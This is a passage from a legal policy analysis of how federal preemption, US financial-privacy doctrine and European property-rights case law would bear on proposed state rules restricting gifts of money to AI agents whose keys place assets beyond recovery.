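A valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

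President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. The order didn't address AI personhood, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law. The commission's theory is harder to dismiss because federal regulations can override state law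 if Congress authorised them, but no court has accepted the theory. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it before any court ruled.

Political pressure has been more effective. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill requiring AI developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

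The bills in Congress would mostly not affect the three draft rules. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, from July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risks. The Act applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it preserves state rules for people who deploy or use AI. A giver or hobbyist is not a developer in either bill's sense. A large developer that released an agent with a sealed key might be both developer and operator, and could then argue that the control duty no longer applied to it.

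Even this limited preemption may shrink. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both houses from January and that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, is rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

The case for a national rule on agents is still fairly strong. On the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. If Ohio allows 30 days to recover an agent's assets and Indiana allows 10, a careful giver has to know which state's law applies. Doug Fiefia, a state lawmaker, objected that three years without new state laws is "a lifetime in AI".

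Existing banking law may be a bigger obstacle than any of these bills to a state imposing a duty on intermediaries. States can't significantly interfere with the powers that federal law gives national banks, and requiring those banks to suspend customers' accounts might do so. Congress could avoid the question by imposing the duty itself.

### Financial records

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but it would do little to stop firms from collecting and sharing information about agents' accounts. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer has no protected privacy interest in records that belong to his bank. In 2020 the federal appeals court that covers Texas applied this reasoning to a crypto exchange's records and to the public bitcoin ledger.

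*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) gave phone users some protection for records of their movements, which phone companies collect automatically, but left *Miller* in place. A register that tracked every payment by every agent's owner might eventually persuade a court to extend *Carpenter*, but the draft duty requires only one name a year. Police who want the private key on the hobbyist's laptop would normally need a warrant.

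### The European test

European law more clearly recognises a right to give property away. Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights entitles "every natural or legal person" to the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, so it protects givers and companies but not AI agents. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), an unmarried mother complained that Belgian law limited what she could give or leave to her daughter. The European Court of Human Rights called the right to dispose of one's property a traditional and fundamental part of ownership, and ruled for her because the limits didn't apply to married mothers.

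A state may still control how people use their property if the law is clear enough to follow, serves the general interest and strikes a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. The European court examines this balance but gives governments wide latitude on economic policy. An American court reviewing an economic law would seldom consider the balance.

The giving ban would probably survive a legal challenge. Its 30-day and $1,000 limits are easy to follow, although "a fair price" is less clear. Keeping assets where a person can recover them is a legitimate aim. The giver loses only the ability to put money beyond everyone's reach, and can still support an agent through a trust or foundation. A ban on all gifts for agents' use, including recoverable ones, would be harder to justify because it would burden givers without preventing much additional harm.

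The penalty could still be disproportionate. In *Ismayilov v. Russia* (2008), a traveller failed to declare more than $21,000 that he had obtained lawfully, and Russia confiscated all of it on top of a suspended prison sentence. The court found this excessive. A state that both imprisoned a giver and kept her $50,000 would have to explain why either penalty alone wasn't enough.

The state may also keep an innocent owner's property, as long as she can ask for it back. In *AGOSI v. United Kingdom* (1986), a German company sold gold coins to two men who paid with a worthless cheque and tried to smuggle the coins into Britain. Customs kept the coins, and the court found no violation, partly because the company could ask customs to return them and challenge a refusal before a judge. If an operator tricked someone into funding a sealed-key agent, she would need a similar procedure before the state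 could keep what she gave.
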